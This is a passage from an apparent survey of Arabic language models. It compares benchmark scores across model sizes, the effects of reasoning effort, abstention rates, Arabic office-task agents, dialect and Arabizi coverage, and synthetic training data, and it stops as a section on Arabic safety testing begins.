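| | ALLaM 7B | 71.2 | 31.2 | 77.7 | 67.5 |
| | Jais 2 8B | 70.4 | 29.1 | 74.6 | 49.2 |
| | Fanar 1 9B | 65.8 | 36.3 | 77.3 | 57.6 |
| | Falcon-H1 7B | 63.3 | 44.0 | 72.4 | 47.5 |
| 32B | Jais 3 32B | 88.6 | 95.9 | 88.2 | 94.3 |
| | Gemma 4 31B | 89.5 | 93.2 | 91.4 | 96.7 |
| | Qwen3.8 27B | 85.8 | 81.6 | 85.0 | 89.7 |
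| | Jais 2 70B | 80.7 | 42.2 | 82.1 | 64.1 |
| | Falcon-H1 34B | 73.7 | 56.2 | 79.7 | 57.4 |
| | Fanar 2 27B | 66.3 | 31.4 | 34.2 | 39.1 |
| 375B | Jais 3 375B | 89.3 | 95.4 | 89.8 | 94.8 |
| | Qwen3.8 Flash-Next | 89.3 | 91.4 | 89.8 | 95.0 |
| | Qwen3.5 397B | 89.1 | 86.1 | 89.1 | 94.0 |
| Closed | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.6 | 98.8 | 95.7 | 97.3 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.9 | 98.6 | 93.8 | 95.4 |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.0 | 91.2 | 89.8 | 91.9 |

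The inheritance questions require both legal knowledge and arithmetic. Islamic law gives many relatives a set fraction of the estate, based on which other relatives survive. If a man leaves a wife, a mother and a son, the wife receives 1/8, the mother 1/6 and the son the remaining 17/24. If he had no children, the wife would receive 1/4.

Jais 3's advantage shrinks quickly with size. This is its lead, in points, over the best other open model in each group, including some that the table above leaves out:

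| Group | ArabicMMLU | Inheritance | Culture | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | +7.3 | +29.1 | +5.4 | +30.8 |
| 4B | +8.1 | +31.7 | +8.1 | +14.2 |
| 7B | +1.2 | +14.0 | −2.0 | +0.1 |
| 32B | −1.0 | +2.7 | −3.2 | −2.5 |
| 375B | 0.0 | +4.0 | +0.1 | −0.3 |

A likely explanation is that a small model can store only a limited number of facts, so its knowledge depends heavily on which language and region its training focused on. A large multilingual model can store much of the same Arabic material. Large models also score close to the maximum, so none can lead by much.

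Differences of less than a point are not meaningful here. In the table, Jais 3 375B is 0.03 points ahead of Qwen3.8 Flash-Next on ArabicMMLU before rounding, but when the Jais developers ran their model three times, it averaged 89.1, slightly below Qwen's single result.

The comparison may also favour Jais 3, because its developers chose the tests, wrote the grammar questions and trained the model on grammatical analysis, though with different material. But the size groups sometimes favour its competitors. For example, the 7B group includes Gemma 4 12B, which has about a third more parameters than Jais 3 7B, even counting the latter's token tables.

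### Where other models win

Gemma 4 31B leads its group of open models on six of ten tests of Islamic, cultural and linguistic knowledge, and the Jais 3 models of similar size lead on three. Qwen is weaker on culture. On Alyah, a test of Emirati heritage and dialect, Gemma 4 31B scored 88.4%, Jais 3 32B 83.0% and Qwen3.8 27B 77.7%. The gap between Gemma and Qwen, which are both multilingual, is about twice the gap between Gemma and Jais 3, so whether a model is multilingual is a poor predictor of how much it knows about the Arab world.

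Some older Arabic models still do well on particular subjects. Jais 2 70B, which its developers trained specially on poetry, scored 73.6% on interpreting poetry, the highest of any open model and slightly ahead of Jais 3 375B. The three closed models scored 84–87%, their widest lead over open models on any of the ten tests.

ALLaM 7B scored 78.4% on IslamicEval, a test of whether models can tell if a statement comes from the Quran or the hadith. This was the best result in its group and higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's 74.0%. Only 231 questions remain in the test after the audit, so the margin of error is about 5 points and the lead over GPT-5.6 Sol could be due to chance. The lead over Gemma 4 12B, which scored 67.5%, is more convincing.

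### The effect of reasoning

Most of the older Arabic models have no reasoning mode, so the first table compares models that think before they answer with models that cannot. The *Jais 3* developers also ran the tests with each reasoning model at its lowest setting. The first figure in each cell below is the score at low effort and the second the score at high effort:

| Model | ArabicMMLU | Inheritance | Grammar |
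|---|---|---|---|
| Jais 3 3.7B | 76.4 → 83.3 | 53.7 → 83.3 | 68.2 → 92.1 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 65.3 → 75.2 | 30.6 → 50.7 | 55.7 → 72.7 |
| Jais 3 7B | 75.0 → 85.2 | 85.8 → 88.5 | 68.7 → 93.2 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 82.3 → 84.1 | 70.0 → 74.5 | 73.9 → 93.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 71.6 → 80.9 | 39.5 → 61.1 | 61.8 → 81.5 |
| ALLaM 7B | 71.2 | 31.2 | 67.5 |
| Jais 3 32B | 81.4 → 88.6 | 60.5 → 95.9 | 74.0 → 94.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.6 → 89.5 | 86.6 → 93.2 | 91.2 → 96.7 |
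| Qwen3.8 27B | 79.2 → 85.8 | 53.8 → 81.6 | 74.9 → 89.7 |
| Jais 2 70B | 80.7 | 42.2 | 64.1 |

With little or no reasoning, ALLaM 7B ties with the newer and slightly larger Qwen3.5 9B on ArabicMMLU and beats it by almost 6 points on grammar. Qwen's lead over ALLaM on these two tests therefore comes from reasoning, not from better knowledge of Arabic. Jais 2 70B also scores slightly higher than Qwen3.8 27B on ArabicMMLU when Qwen barely reasons, though Jais 2 is more than twice as large.

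Jais 3 depends on reasoning more than Gemma does, which matters for anyone who plans to run a model at low reasoning effort to save time or money. At low effort, Gemma 4 12B leads Jais 3 7B by 7.4 points on ArabicMMLU, and Gemma 4 31B leads Jais 3 32B by 26 points on inheritance. Jais 3 keeps its advantage only at the smallest sizes, where Jais 3 3.7B still leads its group on 17 of the 18 general and domain tests.

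At "low effort", some models still reason a little and others don't reason at all. This may explain why the table shows Jais 3 7B scoring 85.8% on inheritance at low effort, far more than the 32B model. The smaller model may have written out more of its working, but *Jais 3* doesn't report answer lengths.

More reasoning can also make answers worse. On IslamicEval, Qwen3.8 27B fell from 72.3% at low reasoning effort to 54.1% at high effort, and Jais 3 32B fell from 86.2% to 78.8%. The task is mainly to recognise a memorised text, so there is little to work out, but it is unclear why the scores fell rather than staying the same.

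### The effects of age and Arabic training

Older tests give some idea of how models compared before reasoning became common. On the grammar test by Zbib and colleagues, which did not allow for reasoning, ALLaM 7B got 74.0%, while Qwen2.5 14B, with twice as many parameters, got 60.7%. The test is small, but the 13-point gap is probably real. An Arabic-centric model could therefore beat a larger multilingual one in 2025, at least on grammar.

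Multilingual models then improved quickly. *Jais 2* reports leading results among the open models its developers evaluated in 2025. Less than a year later, Gemma 4 12B scored 82.3% on ArabicMMLU at low reasoning effort, compared with 80.7% for Jais 2 70B. Reasoning can explain little of that difference, so most of it must come from other improvements in newer models.

Testing the same model before and after Arabic training is the cleanest way to isolate the effect of that training. Jais 3 gained 9 to 35 points over K2 Horizon (see the section on training). Fanar 2, adapted from Gemma 3, gained less. *Fanar 2.0* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reports that continual pretraining raised the average on a set of Arabic tests from 63.3% to 66.6% and left English performance almost unchanged. The team trained three versions on different mixtures of data and then averaged their weights, with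 60% from the version trained on the most carefully selected text.

The two gains come from different tests and training stages, so they don't show that one recipe is better. Neither team gave the same base model an equal amount of further training without the additional Arabic, so some of the improvement may come from newer data or practice with exam questions. Still, a gain of 9 points or more at every size is hard to explain unless the Arabic text helped.

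### Fanar 2's erratic scores

Fanar 2 27B is the newest and largest Fanar model, yet in the Jais 3 comparison it often does far worse than the 9B Fanar 1:

| Test | Fanar 1 9B | Fanar 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics from a Saudi aptitude test | 40.6 | 87.8 |
| ArabicMMLU | 65.8 | 66.3 |
| Science (AraSTEM) | 73.0 | 42.4 |
| Everyday culture | 77.3 | 34.2 |
| Arab cuisine | 68.9 | 34.0 |
| Grammar | 57.6 | 39.1 |
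| Conversation, first answer | 76.5 | 87.0 |
| Conversation, second answer | 62.1 | 10.0 |

The best clue is the score of 10.0 in the last row. An automatic judge rated each answer from 1 to 10, and the developers multiplied the average by ten, so 10.0 is the lowest possible score. The judge must therefore have given a 1 to the second answer in all 80 conversations. A model that has just written good first answers does not lose all ability one message later. More likely, the second answers were empty or garbled, perhaps because the testing software passed the earlier conversation to the model in the wrong form.

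The culture score also looks like the result of a technical failure. The questions have three options, so guessing would give about 33%. If the score were accurate, Fanar 2 would have lost nearly everything Fanar 1 knew about Arab customs, yet Abbas and colleagues report a 3-point rise on a different cultural test. A general problem with multiple-choice questions can't fully explain the score, though, because the mathematics test is also multiple-choice.

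The developers' own results help to separate a difference in method from a fault. On ArabicMMLU, with three solved examples in the prompt, Abbas and colleagues report 67.4% for Fanar 1 and 74.7% for Fanar 2. The Jais 3 team's scores for the same models, before the audit removed faulty questions, were about 63.5% and 63.4%, which is about 4 points lower for Fanar 1 and 11 lower for Fanar 2. If the difference in method affected both models equally, about 7 points of Fanar 2's gap have another cause.

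Fanar 2 can reason selectively, which Fanar 1 cannot, so a problem in handling its reasoning text could plausibly explain its low scores. A low-effort run would have helped to test this, but those results don't include Fanar 2. Some of the low scores may still be genuine. For example, its 31.4% on inheritance is close to the scores of ALLaM and Jais 2 8B. Until someone inspects its raw answers, these figures are poor evidence that Fanar 2 has less knowledge than Fanar 1.

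### Wrong answers and admitting ignorance

Accuracy alone does not show what a model does when it lacks the answer. It may invent one or admit that it doesn't know. The *Jais 3* developers measure this with the non-hallucination rate:

NH = 1 − *wrong* / (*wrong* + *declined*)

Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, gets 15 wrong and declines 45. Of the 60 questions it did not answer correctly, it got 15 wrong, so its rate is 1 − 15/60 = 75%. A second model that gets 90 right and 10 wrong has a rate of 0%, although it makes fewer errors. The rate measures how often a model declines to answer when it does not know the answer, so readers also need the number of correct answers.

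SimpleQA-Verified-Ar contains 1,000 short questions about obscure facts. Gemma 4 translated them from English, and people checked the translations. The published results combine accuracy into an F-score:

F = 2 × *correct* / (*all questions* + *correct* + *wrong*)

Together, F and NH determine how many answers fell into each category. The last column gives accuracy on HalluScore, a set of 621 Arabic questions, 266 of which contain a false or unanswerable premise that the model should reject.

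| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | NH (%) | HalluScore (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais 3 0.9B | 6 | 206 | 788 | 79.3 | 28.0 |
| Jais 3 7B | 29 | 308 | 663 | 68.3 | 55.1 |
| Jais 3 375B | 54 | 220 | 726 | 76.7 | 70.9 |
| Jais 3 375B, low effort | 140 | 856 | 4 | 0.5 | 64.6 |
| ALLaM 7B | 40 | 917 | 43 | 4.5 | 34.8 |
| Jais 2 70B | 45 | 902 | 53 | 5.6 | 49.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 102 | 804 | 94 | 10.5 | 69.7 |
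| Qwen3.5 397B | 528 | 465 | 7 | 1.5 | 68.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 249 | 445 | 306 | 40.8 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 722 | 274 | 4 | 1.4 | 82.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 729 | 271 | 0 | 0.0 | 86.0 |

At high effort, Jais 3 375B gave fewer wrong answers than any other large model in the table, including the closed ones, because it answered very few questions. GPT-5.6 Sol gave 54 more wrong answers than Jais 3 but 668 more correct ones, so it is more useful to someone with no other source for a fact. Jais 3's tendency to decline questions is more useful if the model can look things up, because it can then search when it would otherwise decline.

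At low effort, the Jais 3 models rarely decline to answer, and the abstention rate is below 3% for all six. The 375B model declined four questions instead of 726, giving 86 more correct answers and 636 more wrong ones. A company that switches to low effort for faster replies would therefore get a model that nearly always answers, even when it would usually have declined because it didn't know.

Reasoning effort matters less on AA-Omniscience, an English test of factual knowledge. Jais 3's rate of declining to answer is 70–86% at high effort and still 22–62% at low effort, possibly because the test explicitly allows models to decline. Arabic training alone probably does not produce this caution, since ALLaM and Jais 2 rarely decline. The small Gemma 4 E2B is also cautious. Its rate on the Arabic questions is 84.8% at high effort and 94.1% at low effort, so less reasoning does not make every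 model guess more.

Jais 3's knowledge looks better on HalluScore. Jais 3 375B scores within a point of the best open model, Nvidia's 550B Nemotron 3 Ultra, and close to Claude Sonnet 5. Jais 3 7B beats Jais 2 8B by almost 24 points. Low effort lowers the 375B model's score by about 6 points, far less than the change in its non-hallucination rate might suggest. A model needs some knowledge of the subject to spot a false premise, and it cannot make up for missing knowledge by habitually declining to answer.

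### Completing tasks in Arabic

*Jais 3* also reports two agentic tests in Arabic. GAIA-v2-LILT has 165 questions that require searching and reading several web pages. The other test is the developers' own unpublished set of office tasks.

In one office task, the model acts as a journalist at a Moroccan newspaper and receives a three-page official list of 41 grants to film festivals. It must turn the list into a spreadsheet, check the total of 25,970,000 dirhams, analyse which cities received the money, and write a memo on whether to publish the story. An automatic judge checks the files against 36 criteria. A task counts as solved if the model earns more than 75% of the points.

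| Model | Web search (%) | Office files (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B, Fanar 1 9B, Jais 2 8B and 70B | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Falcon-H1 34B | 9.7 | 0.0 |
| Fanar 2 27B | 12.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 29.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 42.4 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 45.5 | 15.5 |
| Jais 3 3.7B | 45.5 | 38.6 |
| Jais 3 32B | 51.5 | 71.8 |
| Jais 3 375B | 50.3 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 55.8 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash-Next | 50.4 | 82.7 |
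| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50.3 | 76.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57.6 | 69.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 96.4 |

The earlier Arabic models, ALLaM, Fanar 1 and Jais 2, also scored below 1% on every English agent test, so their zeros do not mean that their Arabic is poor. Their developers built them mainly to answer questions, and a few web pages would fill Jais 2's context window.

Office tasks seem to be harder for models in Arabic than in English. The developers compared their set with GDPval, a similar collection of English tasks that they scored in the same way. Of the 21 models that solved at least one task in either set, 18 did worse in Arabic. The two sets contain different tasks, so part of the gap could come from the tasks rather than the language. But Arabic files also present specific problems, such as extracting text correctly from a PDF and laying out a document from right to left.

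On Arabic file tasks, training for the work matters more than model size or a focus on Arabic. Jais 3 was trained on 2,180 recorded Arabic file tasks, and its 3.7B model beats the much larger Qwen3.5 397B. But the newer Qwen3.8 27B, a multilingual model, solves more of the tasks than any Jais 3 model.

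## Dialects and Arabic in Latin script

Most tests of Arabic models are in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), which few people use in text messages. When the Technology Innovation Institute introduced its Emirati test in *Alyah*, it warned that a model can do well on formal news text and still misunderstand a greeting or a short anecdote in dialect. The risk is greater for speakers of dialects with fewer resources. Egyptian has large training sets, a dedicated model and several tests, while Hassaniya, spoken in Mauritania, has almost nothing.

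### Which dialects the tests contain

| Test | Dialects | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Dialectal-Arabic-MMLU | Egyptian, Emirati, Moroccan, Saudi, Syrian | Answer multiple-choice exam questions |
| AraDiCE | Egyptian, Levantine, Gulf | Identify, understand and produce dialect |
| Alyah | Emirati | Interpret expressions, heritage and poetry |
| Absher | Saudi | Interpret words, phrases and proverbs |
| ArabCulture-Dialogue | 13 dialects | Understand and write conversations |
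| QADI | 18 countries, all but Mauritania, Somalia, Djibouti and Comoros | Name the country a tweet comes from |
| FLORES+ | Egyptian, Iraqi, Levantine, Moroccan, Saudi (Najdi), Tunisian, Yemeni | Translate sentences |

A general claim about "dialects" may rest on only two of them. Hugging Face's *Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic*, for example, reports AraDiCE results for Levantine and Egyptian, plus questions on the culture of six countries. According to Alzubaidi and colleagues, AraDiCE's developers built much of it by machine-translating existing tests into those two dialects.

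QADI, which researchers in Qatar published in 2021, has the widest coverage but is the least demanding test. Its 540,000 tweets come from users whose profiles indicate their country, and the researchers filtered out tweets in MSA. In a sample they checked, 91.5% of the country labels were correct. Their classifier reached an average F1 score (which counts both missed cases and false alarms) of 60.6% across the 18 countries. That is far better than guessing, but no system could get close to 100%, because a short tweet is often equally natural in Kuwait and Bahrain. A low score on QADI can therefore mean that a model confuses neighbouring dialects, which matters much less than failing to understand them.

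FLORES+ has about 2,000 public sentences from news, travel guides and children's reference texts, with a version in each language or dialect. Translation into a dialect is hard to score automatically because the usual measures count the words or characters that a translation shares with a reference. Dialects have no official spelling, so a good Tunisian translation can lose points for spelling a word differently. Translation from a dialect into English avoids this problem.

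### Yemeni, Iraqi, Libyan, Sudanese and Hassaniya

Much less material exists in these five varieties than in Egyptian or Moroccan Arabic. The best-documented human-written source for four of them is Lisan, a 2022 collection of social media posts in which native speakers labelled the grammar of each word. The Jais 3 developers used its Yemeni part.

| Variety | Human-written text in Lisan | Machine-written text for Jais 3 | Tests |
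|---|---|---|---|
| Yemeni | About 1 million words | Questions about Yemen | QADI, FLORES+ |
| Iraqi | About 50,000 words | Questions about Iraq, translation pairs | QADI, FLORES+ |
| Libyan | About 50,000 words | Questions about Libya | QADI |
| Sudanese | About 50,000 words | Questions about Sudan | QADI |
| Hassaniya | None | Questions about Mauritania | None of those above |

Fifty thousand words, about the length of a short novel, is enough to study a dialect's grammar but far too little to train a language model to write in that dialect. Other collections exist for some of these dialects, so the table shows the minimum available.

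The country questions come from the set that Gemma 4 wrote for Jais 3. According to *Jais 3*, only the questions about Somalia, Djibouti and Comoros are entirely in MSA, so Gemma must have written some in Libyan, Sudanese and Hassaniya Arabic. Hardly any tests could measure how well it wrote in these dialects.

ArabCulture-Dialogue may help. CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi Researchers Build AI Benchmark Across 13 Arabic Dialects* (2026) describes it as a test of whether models understand and produce culturally accurate conversations. Judging by its name and its 13 dialects, it seems to cover the same 13 countries as ArabCulture, which include Libya, Sudan and Yemen but not Iraq or Mauritania.

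### Atlas-Chat and Nile-Chat

Only three of the better-known chat models target a single dialect. The first was Atlas-Chat, for Moroccan Arabic (Darija). Its developers tuned Gemma 2 on existing Darija datasets converted into requests and answers, new examples written by people or generated by models, and English instructions translated by a language model. They did no large-scale pretraining, so the model's knowledge of the world comes almost entirely from Gemma.

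The developers report that the 9B Atlas-Chat scored 13% higher than a 13B model on DarijaMMLU, an exam benchmark they made by machine-translating questions from MMLU and ArabicMMLU into Darija (Moroccan Arabic). The model was also trained partly on machine-written Darija, so some of its advantage may come from training on text in the style of a translation system, which could differ from what Moroccans type.

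Atlas-Chat was built for Darija in Arabic script. Nile-Chat, for Egyptian, covers both Arabic script and Arabizi. The two scripts share almost no tokens, so a model that has learned an Egyptian word in one of them does not automatically recognise it in the other. For one version of Nile-Chat, the developers used a method called Branch-Train-MiX:

1. They made copies of one base model and trained them separately, so that different copies specialised in different scripts.
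2. They combined the copies into a single mixture-of-experts model. Some layers of each copy became separate experts, and the rest were averaged.
3. They trained the combined model further so that its router learned which experts to use for each token.

The ordinary 12B Nile-Chat, which doesn't use this method, scored 14.4% higher than Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B on Egyptian tests in Latin script, according to Nile-Chat's developers. Qwen2.5 is now two years old, and newer general models were trained on far more Arabizi. For example, Arabizi makes up about 16% of Jais 3's main training text.

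*Jais 2* criticises dialect models of this kind for being narrow in scope and separate from the main Arabic models. The criticism is fair for a company that serves several countries, which would need a different model for each. For a service used only in Egypt, a small Egyptian model may still be cheaper.

### Falcon-Emirati and its score of 84.83%

Falcon-Emirati, released in October 2026, is the newest of the three. The Technology Innovation Institute built it on the 7B Falcon-H1-Arabic, so the base model already knew Arabic well. The newspaper Al Bayan, in *معهد الابتكار التكنولوجي يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026), lists three kinds of training data:

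- original Emirati content;
- MSA texts about Emirati culture and heritage;
- synthetic text based on language resources that the institute designed for the dialect.

The first kind is scarce because the UAE has only about a million citizens, and much of what they write online is in MSA or English. El-Ghawi (2025), in *Web-Based Corpus Compilation of the Emirati Arabic Dialect*, describes early attempts to collect such text by searching the web for promising genres and subjects, and stresses the importance of native speakers' help. The second kind can teach the model about pearl diving or falconry, but not how an Emirati would talk about them. The third is the most interesting, because the generating model can follow a word list or set of phrases from native speakers instead of relying only on its own approximation of the dialect.

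Falcon-Emirati scored 84.83% on Alyah, more than any open model the institute compared it with. That score corresponds to 995 correct answers out of Alyah's 1,173 questions, so the institute evidently used the full test. The Jais 3 developers removed 15 of the questions in their audit. On the remaining 1,158, it would score between 84.6% and 85.9%, depending on how many of the 15 it had answered correctly.

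In the Jais 3 comparison, Gemma 4 31B got 88.4% on those 1,158 questions and Jais 3 32B got 83.0%. Falcon-Emirati is therefore probably about as good on Alyah as a general Arabic model more than four times its size, and somewhat worse than the best multilingual one, though the order is uncertain because the two teams may have scored the answers differently. Either way, its result is strong for a 7B model. But a 3.7B version of Jais 3 from before reinforcement learning got 79.7%, so specialising may add only a few points.

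The institute made both the test and the model, and some of the training data covers the same heritage as the test. A high score shows that the model recognises Emirati expressions and customs, but it is weaker evidence that an Emirati would find its writing natural.

Users can reach Falcon-Emirati through the institute's chat site. The institute also announced Falcon-ASR, a 1.6-billion-parameter speech recogniser that handles Emirati. Al Bayan reports that it beat a 30B multimodal model on Emirati speech. The speech model may matter more in practice than the text model, because people speak the dialect far more than they write it.

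### Learning a dialect from another model

Most of the dialect text for recent models is machine-generated. The largest dialect set for Jais 3 consists of English conversations that GLM-5 and Jais 2 translated into dialect. The developers had a language model score the translations and ran an automatic check for sudden switches into other languages.

They used a stricter procedure for a smaller set of translation and script-conversion tasks. Gemma 4 wrote 812,160 examples, and simple programs discarded those with repetition, leftover English or comments from the model. Gemma then evaluated the rest without access to the reasoning behind them. It identified the variety each text was in, checked that names, numbers and negations had survived, and gave quality scores from 1 to 5. They kept an example only if every quality score was at least 4 and the dialect matched its label. This left 94.3%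 of the translations and 82.5% of the script conversions.

These checks catch careless mistakes, but the same model writes and judges the text. If Gemma wrongly treats a Syrian word as normal in Baghdad, it will use the word in its Iraqi text, approve the text as good Iraqi, and pass the mistake on to Jais 3. A judge from another developer would help only if it were better at Iraqi Arabic, and both models may have been trained on the same few Iraqi websites.

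*Jais 3* shows how much the risk varies between dialects:

| Dialect | Starting text | What the machine wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Palestinian, North Levantine, Yemeni | Public collections of real dialect text | The English translation |
| Egyptian, Moroccan, Tunisian | The developers' own data | The translation |
| Iraqi | English sentences | The Iraqi text, then an English translation of it |

The Yemeni examples train the model to translate text written by Yemenis into English. The Iraqi examples use synthetic dialect text, so if that text is wrong, the model learns to understand Arabic that differs from what Iraqis speak.

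Even the Yemeni data mainly helps the model read the dialect. During instruction tuning, the training procedure corrects the model's errors in predicting the assistant's answers but not the user's text, so real Yemeni sentences in requests give it no direct practice in writing Yemeni. Much of its writing practice comes from answers by Gemma and other models.

Arabizi has a similar problem. The developers turned about 30 billion tokens of English web text into Gulf, Egyptian, Levantine and Moroccan Arabizi. Machine-written Arabizi is likely to be tidier than real Arabizi, in which the same person may spell a word two ways in one conversation. It also has its own faults, and in one check the developers removed 14,738 Arabizi answers that had Arabic letters in the middle of Latin-script words.

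Native speakers could measure the problem by rating a few hundred samples per dialect without knowing which were machine-written. This would cost much less than the training and be most useful for the dialects with the fewest tests.

### From standard questions to dialect questions

Dialectal-Arabic-MMLU has 15,675 questions, or 3,135 in each of its five dialects. Translators adapted them from the English MMLU, so the subjects are the same in every dialect. The Jais 3 audit removed 6.0% of the questions, a slightly larger share than in ArabicMMLU.

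*Jais 3* reports results for three versions of its 3.7B model: one from before reinforcement learning, one after reinforcement learning on the skills mixed together, and one after reinforcement learning on the skills in sequence. The last column shows the difference between the ArabicMMLU and dialect test scores.

| Version | Reasoning | English MMLU | ArabicMMLU | Dialects | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
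| Before | low | 76.5 | 72.6 | 60.9 | 11.7 |
| Before | high | 82.1 | 77.2 | 75.4 | 1.7 |
| After, mixed | low | 76.2 | 73.6 | 61.0 | 12.6 |
| After, mixed | high | 82.7 | 77.9 | 76.0 | 1.9 |
| After, in sequence | low | 77.3 | 72.4 | 60.2 | 12.2 |
| After, in sequence | high | 80.2 | 76.3 | 74.2 | 2.1 |

The drop is only a rough measure of how much dialect lowers scores, because the questions differ. ArabicMMLU includes Islamic studies and Arabic grammar, while the dialect test covers the subjects of an American collection. English MMLU is closer in content. The first version scores 15.6 points lower on the dialect test than on English MMLU at low effort, and 6.7 points lower at high effort.

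In both comparisons, reasoning helps far more in dialect. It raised the first version's score by 14.5 points on the dialect questions, but by only 5.5 in English and 4.5 on ArabicMMLU. The model probably knows most of the answers but has trouble with the wording. Writing out its reasoning lets it restate the question in MSA or English before answering. Nobody seems to have checked whether the reasoning text contains such restatements, though this would be easy to do.

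A company that turns reasoning down to save money will therefore reduce quality most for dialect users. It might miss this if it tests in MSA, where the loss is only about 4 points.

ALLaM 7B and Jais 2 have no reasoning mode, so their scores probably drop more in dialect than those of a newer model that reasons. ALLaM's drop could plausibly be similar to the 12 points seen at low effort. Jais 2 might do better, because its instruction data included 17 dialects. In 2024, AraDiCE found that Arabic-centric models such as Jais and AceGPT beat multilingual ones on dialect tasks, so the older models' weakness is relative to later models.

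The gap between English and MSA has also been shrinking. *Jais 3* cites results on MMLU-ProX, a harder multilingual exam, where Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored 14.7 points lower in Arabic than in English. Gemma 3 27B lost 7.8 points and Qwen3 32B lost 6.9. With reasoning, the much smaller Jais 3 model loses about the same even when going from English to dialect. The tests differ in difficulty, so this is only suggestive, but it fits Gemma 4's good results on Alyah.

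On Alyah itself, by contrast, the first version of the 3.7B model scored 79.7% at low effort and 77.5% at high effort. Reasoning can help a model with unfamiliar wording in a physics question, but it can't supply missing knowledge of the dialect, such as an Emirati proverb.

### Converting between Arabizi and Arabic script

Arabizi is hard to convert to Arabic script letter by letter. Latin *s* can stand for two Arabic consonants, so "seif" may mean "sword" (سيف) or "summer" (صيف). Arabizi also includes short vowels, which Arabic script normally leaves out. To choose the right Arabic spelling, a program has to take into account the dialect and the meaning of the sentence.

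The Jais 3 developers had an automatic judge rate conversions from 0 to 5, and multiplied the result by 20. The 3.7B model's scores were:

| | Egyptian, low effort | Egyptian, high effort | Moroccan, low effort | Moroccan, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 81.1 | 78.5 | 79.0 | 76.0 |
| After, mixed | 84.5 | 75.8 | 81.9 | 81.8 |

A score of 80 corresponds to an average rating of 4 out of 5, so the conversions are mostly good but contain mistakes. High effort never helped here, and in Egyptian it lowered the score by almost 9 points after reinforcement learning. Perhaps the model starts with a correct reading and then changes it.

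The scores changed by several points during reinforcement learning, even though it did not include this task. In the version trained on skills in sequence, the Moroccan score at high effort rose by 7.0 points during mathematics training, then fell by 4.5 points during code training. These changes suggest that developers should retest Arabizi after every update, even one unrelated to Arabic.

### The same questions with full vowel marks

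Adding full vowel marks to the questions in ArabicMMLU slightly lowered the 3.7B model's scores, although the marks remove much of the ambiguity of written Arabic and should make questions easier. Before reinforcement learning, its score fell from 72.6% to 70.0% at low effort and from 77.2% to 73.3% at high effort. This comparison is cleaner than the one with dialects because the questions are the same.

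The likely reason is that almost all Arabic text in training is unmarked. The marks also break words into more and rarer tokens. After mixed reinforcement learning, which included practice in adding marks, the loss shrank to 1.0 point at low effort and 2.7 at high effort. Teachers and publishers of children's books can therefore use marked text with little loss, at least with this model.

Adding the marks is a separate skill. On 1,000 passages, the model with mixed training got 7.2% of the marks wrong at high effort and 8.2% at low effort. But if the model changed any of a passage's original text, the scoring counts every letter of that passage as an error. This happened in 3.4% of passages at high effort and 4.4% at low effort. If those passages were of average length, the error rate in the others was about 4% in both settings. That estimate is still slightly too high, because the test also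 counts valid alternative readings as wrong.

A user who needs a flawless text would still have to proofread, because the model got 44% of passages completely right at low effort and 35% at high effort. A simple program could catch the changed letters by removing the marks from the output and comparing it with the original.

### Understanding a dialect and writing in it

Dialectal-Arabic-MMLU is multiple choice, so it does not test whether a model can write in dialect. Dialect-controlled generation, in which the user names a dialect and the model has to write in it without slipping into MSA or a neighbouring variety, is harder.

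*Jais 3* cites a 2026 study by Al Kautsar and colleagues, apparently the one that introduced ArabCulture-Dialogue. The study found that models did worse in dialect than in MSA at reasoning about culture, translation and writing in a requested dialect. It tested earlier Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, among others, so the newest ones may do better.

An earlier test, Al-Qasida (2025), helps explain the difficulty. Alzubaidi and colleagues describe it as covering dialect identification, understanding, writing quality, and translation between dialects and MSA. Robinson and colleagues, who developed the test, ran it on nine models and found that they understood dialects better than they produced them. The models were fairly fluent when they wrote in dialect, but more often they answered in MSA. Including a few examples of dialect in the prompt largely solved this problem, and the researchers suspected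 that instruction tuning had biased the models toward MSA.

If that is right, part of the problem is easy to fix, because examples in a prompt can get a model to answer in a dialect it has seen often, such as Egyptian, though not in one it has rarely seen, such as Hassaniya. Measuring the result is harder. A program that identifies dialects could check whether an answer is in the right one, but QADI shows how often such programs confuse the dialects of neighbouring countries, and only native speakers can judge whether a sentence sounds natural.

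*Jais 2* includes an example in which a user asks how to say "How are you?" in different Arabic dialects. The model's long, confident answer covers Levantine, Egyptian, Gulf and Maghrebi, with forms for men, women and groups. Libyan appears in a heading but has no greeting of its own, and the answer omits Iraqi, Sudanese, Yemeni and Hassaniya.

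## How models respond to harmful and contested requests in Arabic

Chat models should refuse some requests, such as those for help with violence, fraud or self-harm. Developers train them to do this mostly with English data, and Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) warn in *SalamahBench* that the behaviour does not reliably carry over to Arabic. Estimates of how often it fails vary widely. In one 2026 study, models gave unsafe answers to between 0.2% and 4.6% of prompts, while in another most models did so about half the time. Political and religious questions pose a separate problem because Arabic speakers disagree about which answers are harmful.

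### Six tests of safety in Arabic

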